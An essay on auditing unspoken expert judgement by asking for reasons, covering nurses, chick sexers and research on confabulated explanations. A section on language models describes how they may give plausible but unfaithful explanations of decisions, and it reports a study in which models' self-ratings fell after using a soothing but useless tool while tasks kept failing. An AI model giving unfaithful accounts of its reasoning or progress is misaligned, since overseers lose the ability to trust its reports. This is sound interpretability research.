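# Can unspoken expert judgement be audited by asking for reasons?

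## What an audit by reasons would have to show

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person shows in performance but cannot fully put into words. Riding a bicycle is the stock example. Judgements are harder cases. A radiologist calls a shadow malignant, a bird-watcher identifies a distant speck, and a chick sexer sorts day-old chicks into males and females. Each may be reliably right but able to say little about how they do it.

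Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit are one such case. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by Kahneman and Klein, retells a 1993 study of these nurses by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter. Kahneman and Klein are psychologists from rival schools of research on expert intuition. The nurses could pick out infants who were developing life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. When the researchers asked how they did it, the nurses at first could not describe it.

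A hospital that relies on such a nurse would like to check her judgement before the blood test arrives, and the obvious way is to ask her why she made it. Can an outsider audit an unspoken judgement by asking for reasons? The same question arises for learned computer systems, above all language models, though these systems can almost always give an answer.

### Polanyi's claim

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote at the start of *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". The essay *tacit knowledge* (2020) notes that this phrase defines the tacit only negatively, as whatever one cannot tell. What counts as tacit therefore depends heavily on what counts as telling.

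*Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) had already made a fuller argument. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how, and she may ride just as well with an entirely wrong idea of how she does it. Polanyi explained this by distinguishing focal awareness, her attention to the ride as a whole, from subsidiary awareness, her reliance on the small muscular acts that make it up. She can describe what she attends to, but she knows what she relies on only through its contribution to the whole. If she turns her full attention to the muscular acts, her performance breaks down, much as a word loses its meaning when someone repeats it many times. Polanyi thought that recognising a face, a disease or a species has the same structure, with clues instead of muscular acts. He added that a clue looks different once someone isolates it. If so, an expert who stops to inspect her clues may describe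 something other than what she had been using.

Polanyi accepted that the particulars of a skill might eventually be discovered. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in cycling, but his point was that the cyclist knew how to perform them before any study had found them. He also did not equate the tacit with the unconscious. A skier racing downhill is intensely aware of controlling every part of his body but still could not state the principles by which he keeps his balance.

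The claim also does not justify trusting hunches in general. Some people have real skills they cannot explain, but not everyone who cannot explain a judgement is skilled. As a young man in the Israel Defense Forces, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew each one and could predict how he would do. Feedback from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible validity, but the feeling persisted.

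Some of Polanyi's readers go further than he did. Tsoukas (2002) holds that nobody can capture, translate or convert tacit knowledge, and that it only shows itself in what people do. Taken literally, this would rule out an audit by reasons. But when researchers questioned the nurses about specific incidents, they did obtain a range of cues and patterns, which counts against that view. Tsoukas could reply that a list of cues is not the skill, and he would be partly right. Miletello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills*, looked at how nurses recognise necrotising enterocolitis (NEC), a dangerous bowel disease of newborns. Any of a number of small changes may be its first sign, but an infant is likely to show nearly all of them at some point during the stay anyway. Experienced nurses follow the changes over time and notice when they cluster. A novice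 with the complete list would still have to learn to do that. Experts can therefore explain part of what they know, and a partial account may be well worth having for an audit, provided it is true.

### Accuracy, cause and new conditions

An auditor who asks "why?" may want to know whether the judgement is accurate, whether the stated reason produced it, or whether it will stay accurate when conditions change. In everyday life people don't usually separate these questions, because a good reason seems to settle all three.

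In an experiment that Polanyi took from the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, the experimenters briefly showed a person a series of nonsense syllables and gave him an electric shock after certain ones. He soon began to anticipate the shock when he saw those syllables, but when questioned, he misidentified them. Nobody could have inferred his wrong account from his accurate anticipations, or the reverse. Neither his score nor his answer shows whether he would still have anticipated the shock if the experimenters had printed the same syllables in capitals or read them aloud. That depends on what he had been responding to, perhaps the shape of the letters or the sound.

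The same difficulty arises in practice with the nurses. A few of their cues were the opposite of the signs that indicate infection in adults. A nurse with a spotless record on newborns would draw the opposite of the correct conclusion if she relied on those cues in an adult ward.

Knowing the cause of a judgement does not establish its accuracy either, because the real reason can be a bad one. If conditions never changed, a hospital could record how often the nurse was right and ignore the nurse's reasons. The cause matters mostly because it helps the hospital make predictions. Once the hospital knows which cue the nurse relies on, it can work out where that cue will fail before it does. This is a large part of the advantage an audit by reasons is meant to have over a tally of results, and it depends on the stated reason being the real one.

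### Why the expert cannot say

Sometimes people cannot give reasons because they have no access to the process they are carrying out. Polanyi cites experiments by Hefferline and his collaborators, whose subjects learned to silence an unpleasant noise by twitching a muscle so slightly that they could not feel it. The researchers could detect the twitch only by amplifying the muscle's electrical currents a million times. No interview would have revealed what the subjects were doing. In such cases, an auditor instead has to change the cues and see whether the decision changes, estimate from many decisions how much each cue counts, or, where the judge is a machine, examine its internals.

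In other cases the expert is aware of a great deal but lacks the words for it. People recognise a familiar face at a glance, but any description they gave of it would fit millions of others. Polanyi describes how the British police dealt with this by having witnesses choose the closest eyes, lips and chin from a file of 550 slides of facial characteristics, although the composite picture was still only one clue among others. The medium can matter a good deal. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice but recognised the man in a film of him walking about. Asking such experts to explain their judgement in words will make them look more ignorant than they are. It is better to have them choose between examples, sort them or point, and then see whether somebody else can learn the judgement from what they have shown.

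Sometimes experts give no reasons because nobody has asked the right question. Klein (2011), in *Insight*, recalls his first interview with a fire commander, who could not think of any decision he had ever made and said he just followed procedures. Klein asked to see the manual. "It's not written down," the commander answered. "You just know." Klein soon stopped asking about decisions and asked about particular fires. Another firefighter, equally sure that he made no decisions, described his latest run. He had seen smoke at the back of a single-family house, thought it was probably a kitchen fire, and sent his crew inside with a hose. Klein asked why they had not broken a back window and sprayed safely from outside. The firefighter answered at once that water from outside drives the fire further into the house, so the crew goes in and pushes it out, unless that would endanger a house next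 door. Closing this gap takes a better interview, one about a specific incident in which the expert has a rival course of action to argue against.

Klein takes the exchange as evidence that the firefighter made a real decision but, after long experience, no longer noticed making it. Klein may well be right, but the firefighter could have given exactly the same answer if he had learned the point about driving the fire inwards on a training course and recalled it when asked. An interview can bring out what someone knows without establishing that this knowledge led to the decision. Kahneman and Klein warn that researchers cannot expect decision makers to explain accurately why they decided as they did, and they treat such interviews as a basis for inference.

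In the nurses' case, the inference has some support. Several of the cues had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, so the nurses can hardly have been repeating a textbook, and Crandall and Gamblian confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital. They then built a training programme on the cues. The programme was widely adopted, but this is weaker evidence because hospitals also adopt training that merely sounds right.

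An auditor seldom knows in advance whether an expert has no access to the process behind a judgement or just needs a better question. If she presses for reasons when the expert has no such access, the expert may confabulate, sincerely giving an account made up after the fact. But the hospital loses cues it could have taught to every new nurse if she accepts the first "you just know" when a better question would have worked.

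### Faithful and plausible explanations

In research on machine explanations, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg credited the distinction to earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter, and complained that their field kept blurring it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing regardless of whether the decision was correct or the explanation is faithful.

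The terms apply equally well to people. A nurse who recites the textbook signs of infection when she responded to something else gives a plausible but unfaithful explanation. If she names a cue that is the opposite of the sign in adults, a doctor who trained on adults may find her explanation absurd, but she may be reporting exactly what she responded to. Jacovi and Goldberg fear the plausible but unfaithful explanation more. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that he takes for the program's actual reasoning.

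A panel of readers therefore cannot certify that an explanation is faithful by approving of it. Their approval measures its plausibility, since if they could see whether it matched the process, they would not need it. Usefulness does not establish faithfulness either, as an invented example from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. A program answers questions and highlights the words that supposedly mattered to it. When its answer is right, it highlights random content words, and when its answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though every explanation is false.

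Strict faithfulness is probably out of reach, because an explanation is simpler than the process it describes and so leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of cases. An explanation must still be able to fail this graded standard. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires any check to be able to refute the explanation it tests. The paper cites methods for explaining a neural network that give the same output after someone has randomised everything the network had learned. These methods fail because their output cannot be describing the network.

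### When the expert is a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. Its core is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train the network on enormous quantities of text, adjusting the weights so that it gives a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that comes next. To answer a question, the program uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The network also computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, and whatever leads it to one answer rather than another happens in these intermediate steps.

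Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of a particular task, such as past loan applications and the decisions on them. It shifts the weights until the model's outputs resemble the examples. Nobody writes down the rule the model ends up applying. A fine-tuned model can thus have a skill without having any statement of it, roughly as the cyclist does.

Suppose that such a model turns down an application and the applicant asks why. The refusal and the question are now part of the text, and the model continues it by predicting what comes next, as it would with any other text. The activations behind the refusal may feed into this prediction, so a faithful answer is possible, but nothing in the procedure guarantees one. The training text contains many explanations of why people refuse loans, and from these the model could compose a fitting reason even for a refusal that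 another bank had made. Later rounds of training often reward the answers that human raters prefer, and raters can judge how an explanation sounds far more easily than whether it is true of the network. Jacovi and Goldberg made the same point about an older design, in which a separate component learned to write explanations from human examples. They argued that plausibility dominates in that design, with no guarantee of faithfulness. In a language model, the decision and the explanation come from one network, which makes a connection between them easier to imagine, but someone still has to show that the connection exists.

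The obstacles that keep human experts from explaining their judgements have counterparts in language models. The computation behind the refusal may not be available when the model produces its explanation, the model may be using a feature for which no word exists, or a different question might draw out a truer answer. The nurses said they could not describe what they did, so the researchers knew there was something to look for. A language model will usually give a fluent explanation in all of these cases, so researchers don't get that signal.

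*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) offers some evidence that wording alone can change what models report about themselves. Szeider gave four leading models of late 2025 a data-submission task without telling them it was impossible, and had them rate their own strain from 1 to 7 with every action. They could use a tool that was described as clearing internal buffers and restoring a neutral state, but had no effect on the task. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average, though none of the 200 runs succeeded. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect, and the soothing description produced the full drop even without a soothing reply from the tool. In two of the four models, the effect persisted despite an explicit instruction to ignore such language.

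The experimenter required these ratings, and they concerned a state, not the reasons for a decision, so the result applies to explanations only by analogy. Szeider also leaves open whether the ratings were unfaithful or faithfully followed some internal state that the wording had changed. Either way, an operator who used the falling ratings to gauge progress would have concluded that the work was going better, when every submission was still failing.

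## Chick sexing: what the experts could and could not say

When two psychologists questioned some chick sexers in the 1980s, the sexers were able to tell them quite a lot about how they do it. *Thank God It's Sexy Friday*, a popular science article from The Last Word on Nothing, says however that even the best sexers can't say precisely how they do it. If that were so, there would be little point in asking a sexer for reasons.

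Egg producers want to remove male chicks as early as possible, because males eat feed and never lay. The comb and other obvious signs of sex only appear about a month after hatching. In the late 1920s, the Japanese discovered a difference that a sexer can see on the first day. The sexer holds the chick, squeezes out its droppings and turns its cloaca, the opening for both waste and reproduction, slightly inside out. This exposes a bump the size of a pinhead, called the bead. The sexer looks at it for about half a second under a bright lamp and puts the chick in the male or female tray. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) reports that professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour and are right more than 98% of the time.

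### Learning from checked birds

Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed five professionals, who had sexed chicks full-time for 24 years on average. They had learned by sexing live birds and having an expert check their answers. None recalled any simple diagrams from their training, and none had ever seen a picture of a bead. Hegdé and Bart (2018), in *Making Expert Decisions Easier to Fathom*, call this kind of training weakly guided learning, in which the learner gets labelled examples but no explicit instructions.

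The sexers estimated that they needed about ten weeks to reach 95% accuracy and more than three years to reach their best, which averaged 99.4%. These figures are recollections, but hatcheries kept careful records because they paid sexers for each correctly sexed bird. Much of the later practice went into learning the many forms of the bead, which sexers call types. Some are so rare that a learner has to wait for one to turn up. One sexer counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard that there were over a thousand.

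Psychologists call the result perceptual learning. According to *Multisensory perception as an associative learning process*, Eleanor Gibson defined it as a lasting change in how someone perceives a set of stimuli, caused by practice or experience with them. A trainee who only hears "right" or "wrong" can improve in this way without her or her teacher finding out which property of the bird she has become sensitive to.

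Feedback of this kind also reinforces any cue that works on the practice examples. Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, trained novices for four days to spot tumours on chest X-rays. In one test, the researchers cut the tumour out of each image and asked whether the patient had cancer. The novices did better than before training on images they had practised with, but not on new ones. They had apparently learned incidental details, such as a slightly darker rib cage. A chick sexer sees a new bird every few seconds and can hardly memorise individuals, but he could still learn to rely on a feature that correlates with sex only in the flocks he trained on.

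### From a circled picture to a rule

Biederman had been trying on and off for almost twenty years to find the difference between the nine male and nine female beads in a published figure. He asked other psychologists who had studied the figure, and all but one admitted they couldn't see it either. Then a newspaper profile led him to Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years.

The researchers watched Carlson work and interviewed him. They also gave him a copy of the figure and asked him to circle the critical area in each picture. Once they knew where to look, they found that the male beads were convex and the female beads were flat or concave. This fitted some sexers' description of males as "round" and females as "pointy". The researchers then sketched the two shapes, and Carlson agreed that the difference was diagnostic.

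Carlson's agreement is weak evidence on its own, because an expert may accept a plausible theory of his own skill whether or not it describes what he actually does. The circles are better evidence because he drew them before anyone had proposed a rule to him, but they only show where he thought the information was.

Biederman and Shiffrar also had a theoretical reason to expect a contrast of this sort. A convex outline looks convex from virtually any angle, but an object's apparent length and degree of curvature change as the viewer moves. They argue that people quickly see contrasts that survive a change of viewpoint, but are slow and inaccurate at judging lengths and degrees of curvature. If so, a beginner can easily tell round from flat, but she finds a chick's cloaca confusing to look at and does not know which part of it to compare.

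### Testing the rule on novices

To test whether the rule captured what sexers do, the researchers asked 36 students and faculty members with no experience of chick sexing to judge the sex of the chick in each of the 18 pictures. The novices knew that half the pictures were of males, and they got no feedback on their answers. About half of them then spent about a minute reading an instruction sheet that explained where to find the bead and how to tell the sexes apart. According to the sheet, a male's bead looks round like a ball or a watermelon and is usually larger, while a female's looks either flat or pointed like an upside-down pine tree. Everyone then judged the pictures again in a different order.

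The instructed novices improved from 60.5% correct to 84%. The 16 novices who had no instruction fell from 59% to 54.1%, so judging the pictures a second time did not help. The five professionals scored 72% on the same pictures.

The scores alone would show only that the rule works, since the novices might have improved without judging the pictures as the professionals do. To check this, Biederman and Shiffrar calculated how often each group got each picture right and correlated the results across the 18 pictures. Before instruction, the correlation between novices and professionals was .21, so the two groups mostly found different pictures hard. After instruction, which took a minute to read, it was .82, higher than the .63 correlation between the novices' own results before and after instruction.

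This is much better evidence than Carlson's nod, because people who use different cues should tend to go wrong on different pictures. Before any instruction, for example, the novices did slightly better than chance, but they did badly on some males with small beads and on some females whose beads were large but concave. The researchers inferred that the novices had been taking a prominent bead as a sign of a male.

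All five professionals called one female a male in a picture where the camera angle made her concave bead look convex. This is the mistake we would expect from someone who judges by the outline.

The experiment has weaknesses. The instruction sheet combined the location of the bead, its shape and a hint about size, so we cannot credit the improvement to the shape alone. Perhaps novices who knew only where to look would have worked out the rest. The instructed and uninstructed groups also came from different universities. The experiment included only five professionals. When the researchers split them at random into two groups, the groups' results correlated at just .57, so the figure of .82 is rough.

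Another puzzle is that the instructed novices beat the professionals. The two groups should have scored about the same if sexers applied only the rule on the sheet. The professionals' lower score is partly explained by the pictures, which came from articles by a poultry scientist, Canfield, who wanted to illustrate rare and difficult types. The professionals never missed the most common types, and when Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the results by how often each type occurs, the professionals' expected score rose to 84.1%. But the instructed novices' expected score also rose, to 89.8%, and both are well below the 98% or 99% that sexers achieve at work.

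Biederman and Shiffrar guess that the rest of the gap comes from using pictures at all. With a doubtful live chick, the sexer varies finger pressure so that the bead swells and shrinks, which probably makes the outline easier to read. Most of the professionals had reservations about judging from pictures. The experiment therefore tested part of their skill, in conditions that suited them badly. The professionals may have relied on the outline more than usual because everything else they normally use was missing. The novices had never handled a chick, so they could not have gone straight to work in a hatchery.

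The sexers said that they looked for the bead and also that they matched types. Biederman and Shiffrar think both are true: sexers decide most cases by the outline, and when it isn't apparent they recognise a rare type by details that matter only for that type. If so, a sexer who explained every decision by saying "round" or "pointy" would be explaining most of them faithfully, but not those about rare types. These exceptions matter because some hatcheries required 99% accuracy, and a good sexer's remaining errors are likely to be on the rare types.

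### How far the legend holds

Chick sexers have some idea of how they tell the sexes apart. Some described the shapes of the organ. Carlson could point to the critical area, and his unprompted comments on which types were rare agreed with Canfield's counts from a sample of 10,000 chicks. Every sexer interviewed had a rule against using the remaining difficult birds to even out the numbers when a tray had far too many of one sex. Mississippi State University Extension's *Sexing of day-old chicks*, a page of advice for the public, explains the general principle that the shape of the organ identifies the sex, and warns that there are more than fifteen different forms.

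The legend owes much to philosophical and psychological writing about sexers. Horsey's *The art of chicken sexing* (2002) reports that sexers "in many cases" have no idea how they decide. It quotes R. D. Martin, who wrote a book on the trade and was himself quoting a former colleague: "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." Martin was describing moments when intuition comes into play, and he did not claim that sexers can never give a reason. Pacific Standard's *The Lucrative Art of Chicken Sexing* (2017) repeats Horsey's sentence and calls the skill a riddle. The Last Word on Nothing retells the story without the words "in many cases".

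The colleague may have meant by "nothing there" that no bead was visible, and he may have recognised a rare type without being able to say what marked it. That would fit Biederman and Shiffrar's account, in which sexers could describe the common birds but struggled to describe the unusual ones. Nobody seems to have tested this.

People can be right when they feel they are guessing. In *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* (2023), DiGirolamo, DiDominica and colleagues trained 20 undergraduates for about 45 minutes to recognise healthy and diseased skin tissue in microscope images. The students then saw images for half a second each, judged whether the tissue was abnormal, and said whether they knew or were guessing. They called almost half of their answers guesses. On a measure of how well they could tell abnormal from normal tissue, where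 zero is chance, they scored 1.44 when they said they knew and 0.68 when they said they were guessing. Their guesses also beat chance on new images.

Students who clicked "guess" may only have meant that they had little confidence in their answer. A student with a faint impression of a dark patch might well have clicked it, and nobody asked the students to point to what they had noticed. The result therefore does not show that they had no access to the cue. But an auditor who discarded every judgement given with "I'm just guessing" would lose some real information.

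"Round" and "pointy" were accurate but limited descriptions. An outsider who didn't know which tiny bump they referred to could not apply them, whereas Biederman had already spent years looking at the right pictures. The researchers made more progress by combining the words with Carlson's circles. An interviewer who recorded only the words might have concluded that the sexers had nothing useful to say.

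### Wholes and separate cues

Sexers often feel that they simply see a male or a female. Similarly, bird-watchers can recognise a species by its overall look, which they call its "jizz", when the bird is too far away to make out any detail. Horsey considers two explanations. The expert may perceive the whole at once, in which case there are no parts to list. Or the judgement may rest on separate cues that the expert cannot observe himself using, in which case the cues could still be found even if the expert cannot help find them.

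Horsey favours the second explanation. He thinks it unlikely that anyone could take in something as complex as a distant aircraft or a chick's cloaca as an undivided whole, but his main evidence comes from reading. Fluent readers feel that they recognise whole words at a glance. In Van Orden's experiments, people saw a question such as "Is it a flower?" and then a word, and had to say whether the word fitted. They often wrongly accepted "rows", apparently because they had converted the letters into sounds without being aware of it. Van Orden also used invented spellings that sound like real words. Readers cannot have stored those as wholes, which answers the objection that they might have recognised "rows" as a whole and then recalled its sound. Horsey adds that children learn to read better when teachers explain how letters and sounds correspond than when they have the children memorise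 whole words.

Later research on reading largely supports him. Pelli and Tillman (2007), in *Parts, Wholes, and Context in Reading*, altered the text of a murder mystery to remove one source of information at a time. They replaced letters with similar-looking ones that kept the word's overall shape, alternated capitals with small letters to destroy the shape, or shuffled the words to remove the context. For 11 readers, letters accounted for 62% of reading speed on average, context for 22% and whole-word shape for 16%. Reading therefore depends mostly on letters, even though it feels like seeing whole words. The contribution from word shape seems to come from highly familiar words such as "and", which readers can recognise even when they cannot make out the letters.

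Faces are a harder case for Horsey. If someone joins the top half of one person's face to the bottom half of another's, viewers see a new person. They typically cannot ignore one half even when told to, as *Holistic processing of faces and words predicts reading accuracy and speed* explains. *A perceptual field test in object experts using gaze-contingent eye tracking* describes an experiment by Van Belle and colleagues that used an eye tracker to hide whichever part of a face the viewer was looking at. Viewers still recognised upright faces about as well as when they could see everything, but they did poorly when they could see only the part they were looking at. Ventura and Cruz (2023), in *Domain Specificity vs. Domain Generality*, review studies that found this holistic perception in experts on birds and cars too.

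It is doubtful that this extends to chick sexers. *Perceptual expertise improves category detection in natural scenes* describes a study by Wong, Palmeri and Gauthier, who gave people ten hours of practice with invented objects called Ziggerins. One group learned to tell individual Ziggerins apart, and the other to sort them into categories. Sorting practice did not produce the signs of holistic perception. Chick sexers sort chicks into two categories and never need to recognise an individual chick again, so their training resembles the second group's, though they practise for far longer than ten hours.

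Studies of medical images give some support to both sides. Radiologists who glimpse a mammogram for half a second can tell better than chance whether something is wrong, even when the image shows only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other. Evans and colleagues concluded that a first impression of the whole image can signal an abnormality without indicating where it is. Other researchers, following Kundel and Nodine, think the viewer compares the image with a mental template of a normal one and notices where they differ. DiGirolamo and colleagues suspect that both happen. They found that students who had learned the normal tissue fastest were best at detecting abnormalities when they said they knew the answer. They found no such link when students said they were guessing, but with only 20 students, that could be due to chance.

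In the X-ray study by Sha and colleagues, the trained novices probably relied on the contrast between the tumour and its immediate surroundings, which is more than an isolated part but less than the whole image. They were helped little by a small square that contained only the tumour, or by a new image with the tumour removed, but did much better with a square twice as wide, which included a little of the surrounding tissue. Only 12 people took that test. If the cue was the contrast, a novice who described only the tumour would have left out part of what she was using.

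Horsey's claim is therefore safest in a weaker form. Even a judgement that feels like seeing a whole depends on some properties of the case, and researchers can look for them. These properties may be relations between parts, or there may be very many of them. *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs* points out that people tell men's faces from women's by many cues, including distances between points on the face and the contrast between the lips and the skin, and that each cue is unreliable by itself. An accurate list of these cues would be long and not very informative. Chick sexing was an easy case because the judgement depends mostly on one contrast in one place.

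### When the named cues do not help

People kept chickens for thousands of years without noticing the difference in the bead, so exposure to the birds was evidently not enough. Horsey argues that people can learn cues unconsciously, but only when they are attending to the right thing. Yotsumoto and Watanabe (2008), in *Defining a Link between Perceptual Learning and Attention*, discuss evidence that supports him, at least for learning that involves several stimuli. On this view, a trainer who points at the bead mainly tells the learner where to look, and the learner's visual system then picks up whatever cues there correlate with sex. A sexer could therefore keep repeating the rule he learned in his first week long after his decisions had come to depend on finer cues, though Horsey does not draw this conclusion.

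Novices also may not be able to use the cues that experts name. Marris, Perfors and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods*, asked radiologists how they grade fatty liver disease on ultrasound images. The radiologists named three cues: the brightness of the background tissue, the brightness of the white lines around the blood vessels, and the difference in brightness between the upper and lower tissue. The researchers then trained 200 novices to grade livers on a seven-point scale. The feedback on each practice image gave about half of the novices the correct grade, with arrows, circles and short descriptions pointing out these cues, and gave the rest only the correct grade. Both groups improved by about the same amount, and neither came close to the experts.

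The cues may have been the wrong ones, or too hard to judge, since brightness varies by degrees, whereas a chick's bead is mostly either round or not. But when the researchers questioned the radiologists further, they found that the radiologists did not read the three cues directly off the image. On one image, for instance, an expert might first notice from the blood vessels that the operator had set the machine's gain, its amplification of the signal, too high. That changed which cues the expert considered next.

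## What people do when asked why they decided

The radiologists who graded livers presumably named their three cues in good faith, but their answer was incomplete. They may have noticed how they worked and left something out, or they may have answered from general knowledge of what a competent radiologist ought to look at. An auditor could not tell which from the answer alone, because it would be the same in either case.

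Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people usually explain a decision by using general knowledge to judge what would plausibly cause such a decision, rather than by remembering how they made it. Their example is a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may only have asked himself why people in general enjoy parties and then checked that his worst enemies weren't there, but this would still have felt to him like introspection.

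People pick up such theories from their culture or from seeing which things occur together, and sometimes they just sense that a cause resembles its effect. Most of the theories are reasonable, so the answers are often right, but they are wrong when the real cause is something nobody would think of.

### Reasons an onlooker could have given

In their best-known experiment, Nisbett and Wilson posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer suggested it. The researchers had found the effect by accident, after failing to influence people's choices with smells.

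The stocking experiment suggests that people can miss a cause, but it doesn't show where their stated reasons come from. On that question, Nisbett and Wilson relied on an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, gave her a superb academic record, had her spill coffee over the interviewer's desk, or mentioned a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated her and then said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Because readers saw different versions, the researchers could calculate each detail's actual influence. A separate group of observers, who never saw a file, only answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was attractive.

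The table gives the correlations, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

| What the readers rated | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

The readers knew what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but so did the observers, whose guesses correlated .98 with the actual effects. On the other ratings, both groups were about equally wrong. Nisbett and Wilson attribute the difference to culture, which teaches everyone what is supposed to make a person seem intelligent but has less definite rules about what makes someone likeable.

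Nisbett and Wilson (1977) concluded that an accurate report doesn't prove self-knowledge. To show self-knowledge, the report has to be more accurate than the guess of an observer who has only a general description of the case. This tests for privileged access, the ability to report one's own processing better than an outsider with the same information could. An auditor can use the same test by asking a colleague to explain the expert's judgement. If the colleague gives the same explanation as the expert, it may still be true, but the expert could have given it without any access to her own reasoning.

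*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective, and argues that their participants may have said what they thought the experimenters expected. It also objects that agreement between participants and observers does not show that they reached their answers in the same way, since participants may be remembering while observers are guessing. Other researchers reanalysed the data on the job applicant and concluded that the readers did have some access to their own reasoning. Each correlation is also based on only five details, so a figure such as .14 could easily have been quite different.

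Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong. They added that they were no better than their participants at predicting what would matter. Still, we cannot use experiments chosen this way to estimate how often people are wrong about their reasons in ordinary life, let alone at work.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to show that a particular person had invented a particular reason, which an average over many readers can't do. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and, for some pairs, asked for their reasons. Three times in each session, he used a card trick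 to hand over the other photograph instead.

Participants noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13%) when they happened. Including everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed something raises the figure to at most 26%. People noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but even with unlimited time and faces that looked quite different, they spotted no more than 27% of the switches immediately.

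Participants who were handed the wrong photograph also explained choices they had not made. Some gave a reason that could only apply to the woman they had rejected, such as her dark hair when they had picked a blonde. This is confabulation beyond reasonable doubt. Others gave a reason that fit their original choice, such as liking her smile when the woman in the photograph looked solemn, so part of the real reason could survive the swap.

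Three raters scored every explanation for emotion, detail and certainty, without knowing which ones followed a switch. They found no difference between explanations of real choices and switched ones. People questioned their own motives slightly more often after a switch, but only in 5% of those explanations. An auditor therefore can't pick out the invented reasons by listening for hesitation or vagueness.

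Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is the norm and that truthful reporting needs to be argued for. Their results don't require that conclusion, because an accurate explanation can sound like a mistaken one and still be accurate. Some participants may have simply described the photograph in front of them, which they had good reason to think was the one they had chosen. They do not seem to have been hiding suspicions out of politeness, since Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled this out.

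The effect extends beyond faces to tastes and smells, where people in a later experiment noticed no more than a third of the switches. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* applies the method to investments and pensions, where more is at stake, and reports that in earlier experiments many people missed the switch even when researchers took attention and engagement into account. But a radiologist who has read scans every day for twenty years has far more practice than someone choosing a pension once, and might well notice that she was holding the wrong scan. A hospital that asks its doctors to explain last month's diagnoses from the files could test this by including a few diagnoses they never made. If a doctor fluently defended one of these, that would show that her other explanations proved little.

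### When people can report what they did

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, thought that psychologists had lumped together different kinds of questions. They thought people can report what they are attending to, or have just attended to, because it is in short-term memory, which holds perhaps four items at a time. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in his head will hold the number 315, which is 7 times 45, and can report it. But if he adds 3 and 4, the 7 just comes to him. If a researcher asks how he got it, he can only say he doesn't know or work out an answer.

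The best method, on this account, is to have people think aloud, saying whatever passes through their minds as they work without trying to explain it. Ericsson and Simon concluded from the experiments they reviewed that this may slow people down a little but doesn't change how they do the task. If the researcher has to wait until the task is over, she should ask immediately afterwards, and about that particular case. A general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" invites the person to come up with a theory. A leading question is not much better, because someone can say yes to "Did you use X?" whether or not he used it. It is much stronger evidence if he brings up X himself while describing what he did.

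Ericsson and Simon accept that Nisbett and Wilson's participants were often wrong, but argue that the participants had to guess because the experimenters asked them about things they had never attended to.

Both sides cite a 1931 experiment by Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to fix a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically had the answer within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third ever mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he knew was useless, and all of them credited that one instead. Nisbett and Wilson think this suggests that even the people who named the real hint were guessing.

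Ericsson and Simon also point out that the people in Maier's study who didn't remember the hint had experienced the solution as a single step. Everyone who described more than one step mentioned the hint. This fits their theory well, though it doesn't account for the result with the useless hint. People who solve a problem all at once may have nothing to report, and they will then accept any sensible cause that is available.

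Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, found little convincing evidence in the research they reviewed that unconscious influences affect decisions. They think many experimenters have tested awareness badly. In a fair test, experimenters would ask people about whatever guided the decision straight after they made it, with the same reminders they had when deciding and no motive to hide the answer.

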